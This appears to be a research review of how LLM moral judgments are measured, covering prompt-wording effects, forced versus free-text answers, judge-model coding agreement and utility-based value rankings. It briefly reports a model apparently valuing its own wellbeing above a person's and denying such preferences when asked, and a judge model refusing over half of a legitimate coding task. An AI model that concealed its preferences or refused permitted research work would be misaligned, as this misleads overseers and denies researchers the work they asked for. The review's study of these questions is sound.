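Refusals also cannot explain the whole change. When GPT-4o did take a side on the original prompt, it answered "yes" 14 times and "no" 17 times. If refusals had only replaced some of the "yes" answers it gave elsewhere, nearly all of the remaining answers should have been "yes".

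GPT-4o-mini's perfect score is misleading for another reason. Himmelreich also asked, "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and spelled out what "yes" and "no" would mean. GPT-4o-mini chose "Yes, don't pull the lever" 91% of the time, contradicting its earlier advice, while neither reasoning model ever chose it. Himmelreich notes the problem but still cites GPT-4o-mini as evidence that utilitarian answers do not require reasoning. A tendency to say "yes" could explain the model's trolley answers just as well.

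Even an unchanged prompt produced different results on different days. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever in 30% of replies on 5 March 2026 and in 14% nine days later, although the model version was the same. Himmelreich suspects a change in the software OpenAI uses to run the model. A researcher who had tested a different wording on each date could easily have mistaken this drop for an effect of wording.

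### When two questions have the same meaning

On the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to "Should I push?" 7% of the time, but said that pushing was morally permissible 92% of the time. One moral view could support both answers, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. It would be a contradiction, however, to say that the user should push but that pushing is impermissible.

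This suggests that a flip shows a failure of robustness if no single moral view, applied to the same facts, could support both answers, and if such flips occur more often than they do when the researcher repeats the original wording. The table applies the first condition to the question "Should I tell his daughter about the fall?"

| Second question | Answers that contradict each other |
|---|---|
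| "Should I let his daughter know that he fell?" | Any "yes" paired with a "no" |
| "Is it permissible to tell her?" | "Yes, you should" paired with "no, it isn't permissible" |
| "Would you tell her?" | None, because people do not always do what they think they should |
| "He has fallen twice before. Should I tell her?" | None, because the new fact could matter |

Under the rule, the reasoning models' footbridge answers may also be contradictory. When the prompt described the dilemma, o3-mini answered 71% of the time that the user should push the person. When the prompt only named the dilemma, it answered 53% of the time that pushing was permissible. The figures for o3 were 43% and 9%. A consistent model should not recommend an act more often than it permits it. But the prompts also differed in detail, and Himmelreich did not test the full description with the permissibility question, which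 would show whether the models really contradict themselves.

Extra detail can legitimately change an answer. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares models' decisions on the same dilemmas with and without a statement of the consequences. Depending on the model, the two decisions matched between 73% and 97% of the time. A changed decision is not necessarily an error, because the model might not have expected the stated consequences.

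Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) came close to following the rule in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*. They gave three models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, 50 medical dilemmas and repeated the original wording to see how often the answers changed by chance. They then paraphrased, one at a time, the phrases that expressed the values at stake. As a control, they reversed the meaning of those phrases, for instance by changing which treatment a patient preferred.

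Answers differed from a model's usual choice in 3% of the repeats and in fewer than 9% of the paraphrased trials, even when the paraphrase replaced every word of the phrase. The rate rose sharply when the meaning changed. This control matters because a model that ignored the patient's wishes and always recommended the same treatment would pass any paraphrase test. The experiment did not reword the question itself, so it does not show whether the models would treat "should" and "permissible" correctly.

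### Stories that should not matter

Adding an irrelevant story doesn't change the question's wording, but researchers still have to decide whether it changes the facts of the scenario. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before the MoralChoice scenarios. A pleasant story described a quiet Saturday breakfast, a neutral one described brushing out a hairdo, and an unpleasant one described a drunk man grabbing "you" by the sleeve. The word "Later" then introduced the unrelated scenario. The table gives the average probability of choosing the action that followed a moral rule in the low-ambiguity scenarios.

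| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Shaw and colleagues emphasise that the stories can shift moral judgments by about 30 percentage points. That figure comes from one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and a neutral story alone accounts for about 20 of those points. Llama may mainly have struggled to answer a short question after a long, unrelated passage. The Qwen results are better evidence that the unpleasant content has an effect, because the neutral story did not lower Qwen's score. GPT-4.1's score changed by only about one point.

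In the high-ambiguity scenarios, unpleasant stories lowered the average by less than five points in every model. This seems to conflict with Huang's finding that close cases are the most exposed to bias, but the averages may hide some of the effect. If a story makes a model guess more often, its average moves towards 50%. An average of 96% can fall a long way, while Llama's average in these scenarios started at 56% and had little room to fall. Answers that flipped in opposite directions could also cancel out.

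Some of the shifts may be reasonable answers to a question the researchers did not intend. The prompt asked, "Which of the following would you do?" immediately after a story about "you". In one case, Qwen's written reasoning suggested that an experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. The model seems to have been predicting what a person in that mood would do rather than judging what they should do. The researchers had removed highly emotional stories, such as those about a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties. They acknowledge that people can still disagree about what is morally irrelevant.

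Shaw and colleagues ran a separate test whose results are harder to explain this way. They asked models whether various everyday actions were wrong, after a story in which the model, as the judge, had an unpleasant experience. Qwen's average probability of answering "It's wrong" was 12% with no story, 17% after a neutral one and 33% after an unpleasant one. An unpleasant experience for the judge does not make someone else's action worse, so this increase is a failure of robustness. GPT-4.1's probability rose from 29% with no story to 35% after a neutral one and 33% after an unpleasant one, so unpleasantness does not explain its shift.

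## Free answers compared with forced answers

Röttger and colleagues object that users rarely supply a list of answers. This objection matters most if models take a different side without a list. Several research teams have tested this by giving models the same cases with and without one. Some found close agreement, while one found that the verdict differed more than half the time.

### Reddit posts with and without labels

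*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports the largest gap. Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva gave 2,939 posts from early 2025 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B. The posts came from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The models had to choose one of the forum's five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information to judge. The fifth verdict makes this an expanded choice, but the models rarely used it.

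At first, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the labels and edited the posts.

| What they changed | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same post, three times | 8.3% |
| An irrelevant detail | An added sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to sway the model | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The way the story is told | "The main person" instead of "I" | 24.3% |

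The first row gives the share of posts on which a model's three answers to the same text did not all agree. On average, irrelevant details changed verdicts no more often than repeating the same text did. GPT-4.1 was an exception, at 7.3% for irrelevant details and 3.9% for repetition.

The 24.3% figure for changed verdicts averages two kinds of rewriting. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of the verdicts, while keeping "I" and mainly removing the references to Reddit and its slang changed 21.3%. Narrative perspective, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give as the cause, therefore can't explain most of the effect. The prompts for the rewritten posts also replaced the forum's abbreviations, such as NTA for "Not the Asshole", with labels such as "Not_At_Fault", which may account for part of it.

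The sentences meant to sway a model sometimes had the opposite effect. In one post, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models answered that no one was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and all three blamed him. This may not be an error, because people also judge someone more harshly for showing no doubt.

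Next, they kept the posts the same and changed the instructions. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, rather than after, changed 22.8% of the verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, a message that the model receives before the user's, changed 22.5%. That rate varied by model, from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1. The two versions of the instructions also define the labels in slightly different words, so the move may not be the only cause.

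By far the biggest change came when the researchers removed the labels and instructions and sent only the post. The models replied in free text, a judge model sorted the replies into the five verdicts, and 55% of the verdicts changed. The share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies gave no verdict.

These rates would be lower for a typical set of posts. To have enough examples of every verdict, van Nuenen and Sachdeva picked equal numbers of posts that GPT-4.1 had placed in each of the four definite categories. In the full collection, 55.6% of the verdicts blamed the other party. Across the four sets of instructions, including the bare post, 40.5% of these verdicts changed at least once, compared with about 80% for each of the other verdicts. The average rate of change is about 71% if each category makes up a quarter of the sample, but it would be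 about 58% if 55.6% of the verdicts blamed the other party. This estimate is rough because the researchers balanced the sample on GPT-4.1's verdicts and not on each model's own, but it suggests that a large effect would remain.

The 8.3% figure for repeated posts is also too low a baseline for these comparisons. It comes from the full collection, where close cases are rarer, and models' answers are least consistent on those cases.

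The cause of the drop in blame is harder to identify, because removing the instructions changed several things at once. The labelled prompt described the model as a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas and gave it a stranger's post to judge. A bare post looks like a message from the narrator, and a model may assign less blame to the person it is responding to. Many posts also include the question "Am I the asshole?", so removing the instructions didn't completely remove the request for a verdict. The experiment is a good guide to what people will read when they paste such a post into a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the labels made the models assign more blame.

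Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested reasoning models, but only with the labelled prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions on 69.2% of the posts with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. The figures for DeepSeek were 61.3% for its reasoning model, R1, and 58.6% for V3. Reasoning helped far more in Huang's experiment, where it greatly reduced the largest yes/no biases. Both results make sense if reasoning helps a model ignore an answer word but doesn't help it decide who is to blame in a close case. The verdicts agreed on 37.9% of the Reddit posts where the models reconsidered the case in their written reasoning under every set of instructions, compared with 76.2% of the posts where they never did.

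### From a reply to a recorded answer

Researchers who compare two formats usually also compare two ways of recording an answer. If the prompt labels the answer options, software can search the written reply for a label. Researchers can instead measure the probability that each label will be the first token, as Debevc and colleagues did with the Political Compass Test.

A model's first-token probabilities can give a different result from its written answers. Suppose a model must answer A to tell the neighbour's daughter or B to keep the promise. It gives "A" a 12% chance of being the first token, "B" an 8% chance and "I" an 80% chance. A researcher who rescales the first two to add up to 100% will record 60% support for telling her. But if every reply that starts with "I" continues "I'd keep the promise, so B", then 88% of the written answers are B.

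In *My Answer is C* (2024), Wang and colleagues report that chat models' first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented what the models wrote. They consider the method especially unreliable on sensitive topics, where models often refuse to answer. The probabilities also depended more on the prompt's format than the written answers did, and showed a stronger preference for particular options. A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (2024), varied the prompts in many ways and found that the written answers were more stable. The two methods were about equally stable for only one model, Mistral, whose first tokens matched its text.

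Later evidence is less favourable to free text. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues, who gave the World Values Survey to ten models and found every scoring method unstable. The most robust was sequence perplexity, which is based on the probability a model assigns to a whole answer rather than only its first token. Researchers can seldom use either kind of probability with current commercial models because companies rarely release them. If a model writes out its reasoning first, its first token is also a poor predictor of its final answer.

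If a published comparison finds a gap between a model's first-token probabilities and its free text, the open-ended format may not be the cause, because the model might have chosen a letter that matched its free text if it had written out its answer to the forced-choice question.

A free-text answer contains no label for software to extract, so a person or a judge model has to assign one. That person or model may misunderstand the answer, and this source of error affects only the free answers.

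### How well coders agree

To check a judge model, researchers compare its labels with those of human coders, and the human coders' labels with each other. The percentage of matching labels is hard to interpret because coders sometimes agree by chance, especially when they have few categories to choose from. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which the two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If both coders blame the narrator in half of the replies, pₑ is 0.5, so a raw agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6.

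| Who coded the replies | Categories | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, Reddit replies | Five verdicts | 66.1% | 0.57 |
| The same people, the same replies | Narrator to blame or not | 88.7% | 0.76 |
| Two people, paragraphs about human rights | Five steps from rejection to endorsement | 56% | 0.43 |
| Two judge models, Huang's free-text verdicts | One course, the other, or no commitment | 99.3% | 0.985 |

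The coders of the Reddit replies mostly agreed on whether the narrator was to blame. They had more trouble deciding whether the other party shared the blame, or whether a reply cleared everyone or gave no verdict. Huang's judge models had an easier task, because the prompt had asked the tested model to choose between two courses of action. Two judge models can also make the same mistakes, so their near-perfect agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than the same agreement between two people would be.

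Kappa can mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people check 100 edited posts for unwanted changes. One passed 99% of the posts and the other 95%, and they agreed on 94%. Two people passing posts at random at those rates would agree on 94.1% (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05), so kappa is −0.02. The two people rejected too few posts for the check to show much about whether they would reject the same ones, and the low kappa doesn't mean that the edits were bad.

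Coding errors alone can make a model appear to change its verdict between formats. Suppose a model takes the same side in both formats on each of 100 posts. Its forced answers are already labelled, but a judge model has to code its free answers. If the judge model codes 80 of these correctly, the researcher will record 20 false changes of verdict.

If some verdicts really do change, the calculation needs another term, because an error can also hide a flip by restoring the original label. Let t be the true share of changed verdicts and a the share of replies that the judge codes correctly. If the judge's errors fall evenly on the four wrong labels, the measured share of changes is

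m = 1 − (1 − t)a − t(1 − a)/4

The next table applies this to the Reddit result, where m was 55%.

| Replies the judge codes correctly | True share of changed verdicts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 55% |
| 90% | 51% |
| 80% | 47% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 52% | 18% |

The last row corresponds to a real test on 59 free replies, in which the judge's labels matched one person's 47.5% of the time and another's 55.9%, an average of 52%. The researchers had deliberately included many ambiguous replies, and the two people agreed with each other on only about two thirds of them, so the judge was probably more accurate on ordinary replies. The true share of changed verdicts is still likely to be below 55%, but the test is too small to estimate how far below.

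The judge also recorded "no verdict" for 40% of the test replies, while the human raters did so for 15% to 19%. The figure of 21% for free answers that gave no verdict is therefore probably too high.

Coding errors are a less likely explanation for the drop in blame. Even if every reply coded as "no verdict" had really blamed the narrator alone, the share doing so would have been only about 30%, compared with 38.2% with labels. The judge also agreed well with both people on whether the narrator was to blame at all (kappa 0.79 to 0.90). When the researchers removed the labels, 775 verdicts moved from blaming the narrator to clearing them and only 100 moved the other way, an imbalance that random errors would not produce.

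### Human rights on a scale and in a paragraph

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) avoid one problem with the Reddit comparison by asking models for a judgment in both formats. They had GPT-4.1 write 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, and translated them into seven other languages. In one scenario, people in hurricane shelters must wear electronic wristbands that track their movements.

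Eleven models then answered the question "Is this action acceptable?" in two formats. In one, they gave a number from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement), with 3 as neutral. In the other, they explained their reasoning in a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 placed on the same scale. In this report's terms, the first format is an expanded choice and the second is close to a free-text verdict.

How well the formats matched depended on the model. For two Qwen models, the ratings and paragraphs had similar distributions, but for Llama 3.3 70B the distributions differed in every language. Samway and colleagues read the ratings from token probabilities when these were available, which could have created some of the gaps. But they used this method for both Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, and Qwen 2.5's ratings still matched its paragraphs well.

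To code the paragraphs, the researchers first tried Claude Sonnet 4, but it refused more than half of the time. They switched to GPT-4.1, whose scores in a test exactly matched one human coder's on 80% of the replies and another's on 62%. The two people exactly matched each other on only 56%, though they were within one step on 95%. Such errors affect average scores less than flip counts, because a score that is a step too high on one reply can cancel one that is a step too low on another.

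To compare the models with people, Samway and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate 20 of the English scenarios. None of the eleven models differed significantly from the students when they answered on the scale, but nine did when they answered in free text. The researchers suggest that a model can look well calibrated in a contained test but diverge from people in a more natural one. The table shows how far four of the models were from the students' average. A positive number means the model was more willing than the students to accept limits on rights.

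| Model | Gap on the scale | Gap in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3 | +0.39, not significant | +0.28, significant |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.34, not significant | +0.30, significant |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.24, not significant | +0.85, significant |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.14, not significant | −0.60, significant |

The contrast between none and nine exaggerates the effect of the format. Mistral Medium 3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were closer to the students in free text than on the scale, yet only their free-text gaps were statistically significant. One likely reason is that the researchers coded five free-text replies per scenario, while the published scale averages appear to come from a single whole-number rating per scenario. More replies make a gap of the same size easier to detect.

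The format still made a difference. Across the eleven models, the average gap, ignoring direction, doubled from 0.22 on the scale to 0.44 in free text. The scale also made the models look more alike than free text did. On these 20 scenarios, their average ratings all lay between 2.90 and 3.25, near the neutral point. In free text, the averages ran from 2.26 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 3.71 for Llama 4 Maverick.

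The students are a weak standard, however, because any two of them gave the same rating only 21% of the time, and their individual averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60. The models' free-text averages spanned a range about as wide.

Format also influenced the answers less than an explicit instruction about which side to take. Samway and colleagues told the models to act as staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English free text, the average difference between the two roles was 3.10 points on a scale that spans four.

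### Close agreement in some studies, large gaps in others

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found more reassuringly that models were relatively consistent between forced and free answers. They asked models questions such as "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and read the probabilities of the listed answers. They then asked the same models for arguments about those questions, and a judge model, Llama 3, decided which answer each passage leaned towards.

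Models may take the same side in their own words as in forced answers, as long as the prompt makes them decide. This could explain why the results conflict, but it fits only two of the comparisons. In Huang's free-text arm, the models had to choose a course of action, and their choices closely followed their ratings. In the Reddit study, the big gap appeared when the researchers stopped telling the models to judge.

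| Study | Did the free-text prompt ask for a side? | Did free text match the listed answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Yes, one of two courses | Closely |
| Röttger and colleagues | Yes, agree or disagree | Often not; both models changed sides on about a third of the statements |
| Samway and colleagues | Yes, whether the action was acceptable | It depended on the model |
| Moore and colleagues | No, only for arguments | Fairly well |
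| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Not in the instructions, though many posts did | Often not; 55% of verdicts changed |

Close matches and large gaps appear both with and without a request for a side, so the request can't be the whole explanation.

The format of a question appears to affect whether a model takes a side at all. Huang's models did so far more often than those in the Reddit study, but the two studies used different cases and models. Röttger and colleagues provide better evidence. GPT-3.5 hardly ever chose one of their listed answers until they instructed it to.

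Whether a model takes the same side in both formats depends partly on how well its forced answers are measured. Huang compared free text with yes/no answers balanced across versions of the question. Answers to a single version would have matched the free text much less well for a model with a strong tendency to answer "no", such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Moore and colleagues found that smaller models favoured options by their position, but the larger models used to compare the formats did not.

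Röttger and colleagues, by contrast, did not balance the options, and when their models' answers changed in free text, they changed only from agreement to disagreement. Something about the listed options may have drawn the models towards agreement, but a pull towards disagreement in the free-text prompts could have produced the same result. If the list was the cause, the free answers were more accurate, and the gap between the two sets of answers measures an error in the forced format.

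The judge's instructions also affect the comparison. A passage of arguments need not contain a verdict, but Moore and colleagues asked their judge to choose which answer the passage leaned towards. If a model wrote three strong arguments for assisted dying and one weak argument against it, the judge could record support even though the model had never stated a view. Their three judge models agreed fairly well, with a median of about 0.7 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders. In the Reddit study, the judge had a category for replies with no verdict and used it too often. The same free replies could therefore look consistent with the forced answers under one of these coding rules and inconsistent under the other.

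The studies also measured agreement differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted any change between five verdicts, whereas Huang reported correlations, which stay the same when every score shifts by the same amount. Suppose a model's tendency to blame the narrator in five posts is 0.9, 0.65, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 with labels, and 0.2 lower for each post in free text. The correlation is 1, but if the model blames the narrator whenever the number is above 0.5, two of the five verdicts change. The greater leniency of the free Reddit replies could be a similar shift, and if so, most of it would not show up in a correlation.

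The balanced Reddit sample contained an unusually large share of close cases, where verdicts change most easily. Moore and colleagues found models less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones, but a model may have a settled answer even on a controversial topic such as euthanasia, while it may not have one about a quarrel over a cup of tea.

Some of the most striking figures don't isolate the effect of format. Didenko and colleagues describe a test called STONIC, in which models' answers to a values questionnaire had a median rank correlation of 0.04 with the values in their free-text responses to situations. The questionnaire and the situations posed different questions, so a model could answer each question identically in both formats and still produce a correlation near zero.

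To separate the effect of asking a model for a decision from the effect of letting it write freely, a researcher would have to vary each while holding the other constant.

| | The prompt asks for a decision | The prompt does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Listed answers | Forced or expanded choice | The options alone, with no instruction to choose |
| The model's own words | Free-text verdict | Free-text advice |

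None of the five studies covers all four combinations. Röttger and colleagues came closest, leaving out only free-text advice. A better experiment would give the same cases to current models in every combination, balance the listed answers, and use the same judge and coding rule for all free text. If the request affects the answers more than the freedom to write does, free-text verdicts should resemble the forced choices more than they resemble the free-text advice.

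## From single answers to a ranking of values

A claim such as "this model ranks care above loyalty" combines many answers. The simplest method is to count how often the language model chooses each value, but this gives a win over a strong rival no more weight than a win over a weak one. Many researchers instead fit a statistical model that gives every option a score and predicts each choice from the difference between two scores. Any bias in the individual answers can also affect the scores, and the statistical model adds its own assumptions.

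### Turning choices into scores

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two events at a time, labelled A and B, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer with one letter. For each pair, they sampled ten answers with the events in each order.

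They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of an option, called its utility, as a number that varies from one comparison to the next. The variation follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Option x wins whenever its number is the higher of the two, so

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. In an invented example, care has a mean of 1.0, fairness 0.4 and loyalty 0. Each has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the square root is 0.71.

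| Comparison | Difference in means | Divided by 0.71 | Predicted wins for the first value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care against fairness | 0.6 | 0.85 | 80% |
| Fairness against loyalty | 0.4 | 0.57 | 71% |
| Care against loyalty | 1.0 | 1.41 | 92% |

In a real study, the software works backward from the observed shares, adjusting the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares match them as closely as possible. The standard deviations also affect the predictions. If loyalty's standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 0.5, care would beat loyalty only 74% of the time, although the ranking by means would be the same.

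Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 events, concentrating on events that had close estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of its choices on pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

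GPT-4o's choices were therefore far from arbitrary, and a single ranking summarises them well. Mazeika and colleagues go further and conclude that coherent value systems have emerged in language models. But a good fit does not show what the ranking measures, because a ranking would fit equally well if a model always picked the more cheerful description.

### From utilities to exchange rates

The most striking results compare human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of saving different numbers of people and fitted the curve

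U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of people, a is the slope of the curve, and b is the utility of saving one person. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their curves reach the same utility. If Japan and the United States both have a slope of 0.5, and b is 1.15 for Japan and 0 for the United States, one Japanese life has a utility of 1.15. Ten American lives have the same utility, because 0.5 × ln 10 = 1.15, so the exchange rate is ten to one.

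For GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues report a rate of roughly this size between American and Japanese lives, and a rate of about ten Christian lives to one atheist life. They also report that the model values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They say it may deny such preferences when asked directly, and they treat the exchange rates as evidence of biases that direct questions miss.

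These rates are very sensitive to small changes in utility. When the slopes are equal, the rate is e^(gap/slope), where the gap is the difference between the two values of b. Halving the gap in the example cuts the rate from 10 to about 3.2. The effect is more extreme when the curves are nearly flat. With a slope of 0.02, a gap of 1 would give a rate of about 5 × 10²¹.

That number is plausible. In the first version of the paper, the chart comparing the wellbeing of particular people includes a rate of 6.4 × 10²¹. The utilities behind these comparisons cover only about 0.1 to 10 quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life. A nearly flat curve could explain the figure if GPT-4o's choices depended on who received the extra years but hardly on how many they received. Mazeika and colleagues excluded people whose curves fitted badly, but this would not exclude a flat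 curve that fitted well.

They also tested whether the utilities stayed similar when the prompt changed. They translated the prompt into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced A and B with other labels, and placed the question after long programming tasks. The utilities from different versions correlated strongly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

Such correlations are weak evidence that exchange rates are stable. Suppose a researcher estimates the utilities of saving 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people in each of the two countries from the example. If a new prompt halves the utility gap between the countries, the old and new utilities have a correlation of 0.98. If the gap disappears and the exchange rate drops from ten to one, the correlation is still 0.91. Most of the variation in these utilities comes from the number of people, so the correlation depends little on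 how the model compares the countries.

### A choice between lives or between pieces of news

Critics of the paper objected that a forced pick records an answer even if the model rejects the premise. A person who has to choose between saving 500 Muslims and 600 Christians might find the comparison offensive and name a letter only because the instructions require one. Defenders replied that meaningless picks would not produce such consistent utilities. Consistency is good evidence against random picks, but a model could reject the premise and still pick by a simple rule, such as favouring people from poorer countries. Coherent utilities would then not show that the model would sacrifice ten people for one.

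Another objection is that a model could treat the two options as pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. The prompt calls them "observations about the state of the world" and does not say that choosing one prevents the other. News that an American has recovered from malaria is good, but it also means that an American was infected, which is surprising and worrying. An infection in Nigeria would not be a surprise, so a model could prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Nigerian lives more.

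Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that the experiment mentioned only terminal illness, which occurs everywhere. That weakens the malaria example but does not fully answer the objection, because the chance of surviving an illness also depends on a country's healthcare. Mazeika's team had considered this and tried adding that the people "would otherwise die". He reported that this hardly changed the size of the preferences.

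One critic used the released code to test a different template, in which each option stated what happened to both groups (for example, 600 Christians survived and 500 Muslims died, or the reverse). With this template, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions, although the rates were still not exactly equal.

Mazeika first answered that the original options were never meant to be mutually exclusive. He said a prompt that made them so would describe different states of the world, and he would not expect identical utilities. He later argued that the wording with "would otherwise die" clearly implied that only one group could survive. These answers are hard to reconcile. If both groups could survive, the ten-to-one rate is not a rate at which GPT-4o would trade lives. But if only one could, the critic's template spelled out what the original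 already implied, and should have made little difference.

In the limitations section of the paper's later conference version, Mazeika and colleagues partly concede the point. They explain that each event describes the world relative to a starting point that the prompt does not specify, so each model can assume its own. They report little distortion in practice, and they still describe GPT-4o as willing to trade American lives for Japanese ones.

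The critic's result shows that the size of the preference depends on the wording, so a researcher cannot report ten to one as a general fact about GPT-4o. But the result doesn't establish the correct exchange rate either. Mentioning both groups and their deaths in every option makes the question look more like a test of equal treatment, and a model may have learned to treat groups alike in such tests.

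The claim that GPT-4o is selfish has a similar problem. In a smaller test, the same critic found that GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of life for "you" much less when the prompt added that "you" were an AI assistant. The original question may therefore have measured how GPT-4o values an unspecified "you", which it could have taken to mean a person.

Mazeika also said that exchange rates move much closer to one when a model reasons before it answers. The robustness checks in the conference version do not include this comparison. If he is right, the large rates describe answers given without reasoning, whereas many current models reason first. Huang's yes/no experiment offers some support, because its largest biases also shrank with reasoning. Mazeika accepted that a model has no single utility function and suggested that its values depend on how much thinking it can do.

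### Whether "always A" means indifference

GPT-4o often picked "A" whichever option came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked "B". Both did this mainly when they had no strong preference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models have learned to express indifference this way when a prompt forces them to choose. If a model picks "A" in all 20 answers, each option wins ten times, so averaging the two orders gives a tie.

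The paper gives two pieces of evidence for this. In a wide range of models, utilities fitted to answers averaged over both orders predicted new choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between a car and $3,000, but stopped doing so when the sum rose to $10,000 or fell to $1,000, as one would expect if the car and $3,000 were worth about the same to it.

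Averaging is a sound way to remove a position effect. But the improved fit does not show that the effect reflects indifference, because averaging would also help if position biased the model towards one letter. Such a bias would mainly decide the close cases, as in Huang's yes/no questions, and Mazeika and colleagues found that pattern.

The difference between these explanations matters when preferences are weak. Suppose a model has a bias toward the letter "A" worth 0.4 on some scale of preference, and its answers otherwise follow its preferences closely. If it prefers the car by 0.1 or 0.3, it will still pick "A" in both orders, and the average will show a tie. That tie would be correct for an indifferent model, but here it hides a mild preference.

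Averaging also hides whether a model rejects the premise of the question. A model that treats all lives as equal, one that objects to the question and one that is undecided between two groups could all choose each group ten times. A neutral option would separate some of these cases, and the models in *Mind the Gap* often chose one when comparing values in the abstract. If a model answered "equal" whenever it could but favoured Japanese lives when forced to choose, a researcher would need to report both results.

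In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the results of survey-based tests of language models' cultural values varied considerably with how the questions were presented. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues also did not reliably predict its agreement on others. These findings conflict with the stable utilities in Mazeika's robustness checks, but the two teams measured different things. A ranking that runs from an asteroid impact to a fall in global poverty can stay stable overall even if the order of similar items changes.

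### Do the utilities predict anything else?

If the utilities describe more than a model's choices between "A" and "B", they should predict what it does in other settings. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time, which shows that the utilities are not just a product of the lettered format. But these are still hypothetical questions about what the model prefers, so the test mainly shows that two ways of asking give similar answers.

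*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used preferred outcomes as prizes to test whether they also motivate a model. Zhou and Ackerman first estimated the utilities that seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, assign to policies or to numbers of lives saved, grouped by nationality, religion or animal species. The utilities again fit well, predicting 94.4% of new choices on average.

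Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes. As a check, Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt.

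| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first | Combinations of model and task with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Added plea to do well | No plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, and the judges detected the improvement, so an insensitive test does not explain the result in the first row. Promised outcomes could also affect the writing. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the text won only 40.5% of comparisons against text written with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere.

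That conclusion is justified for effort, but it doesn't make the rankings meaningless. Most of the outcomes were good causes, and a translator who prefers one charity to another may work equally hard for both. Translation quality is also weak evidence of which group a model would favour when allocating aid. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Utilities may therefore predict a model's recommendations better than its task performance.

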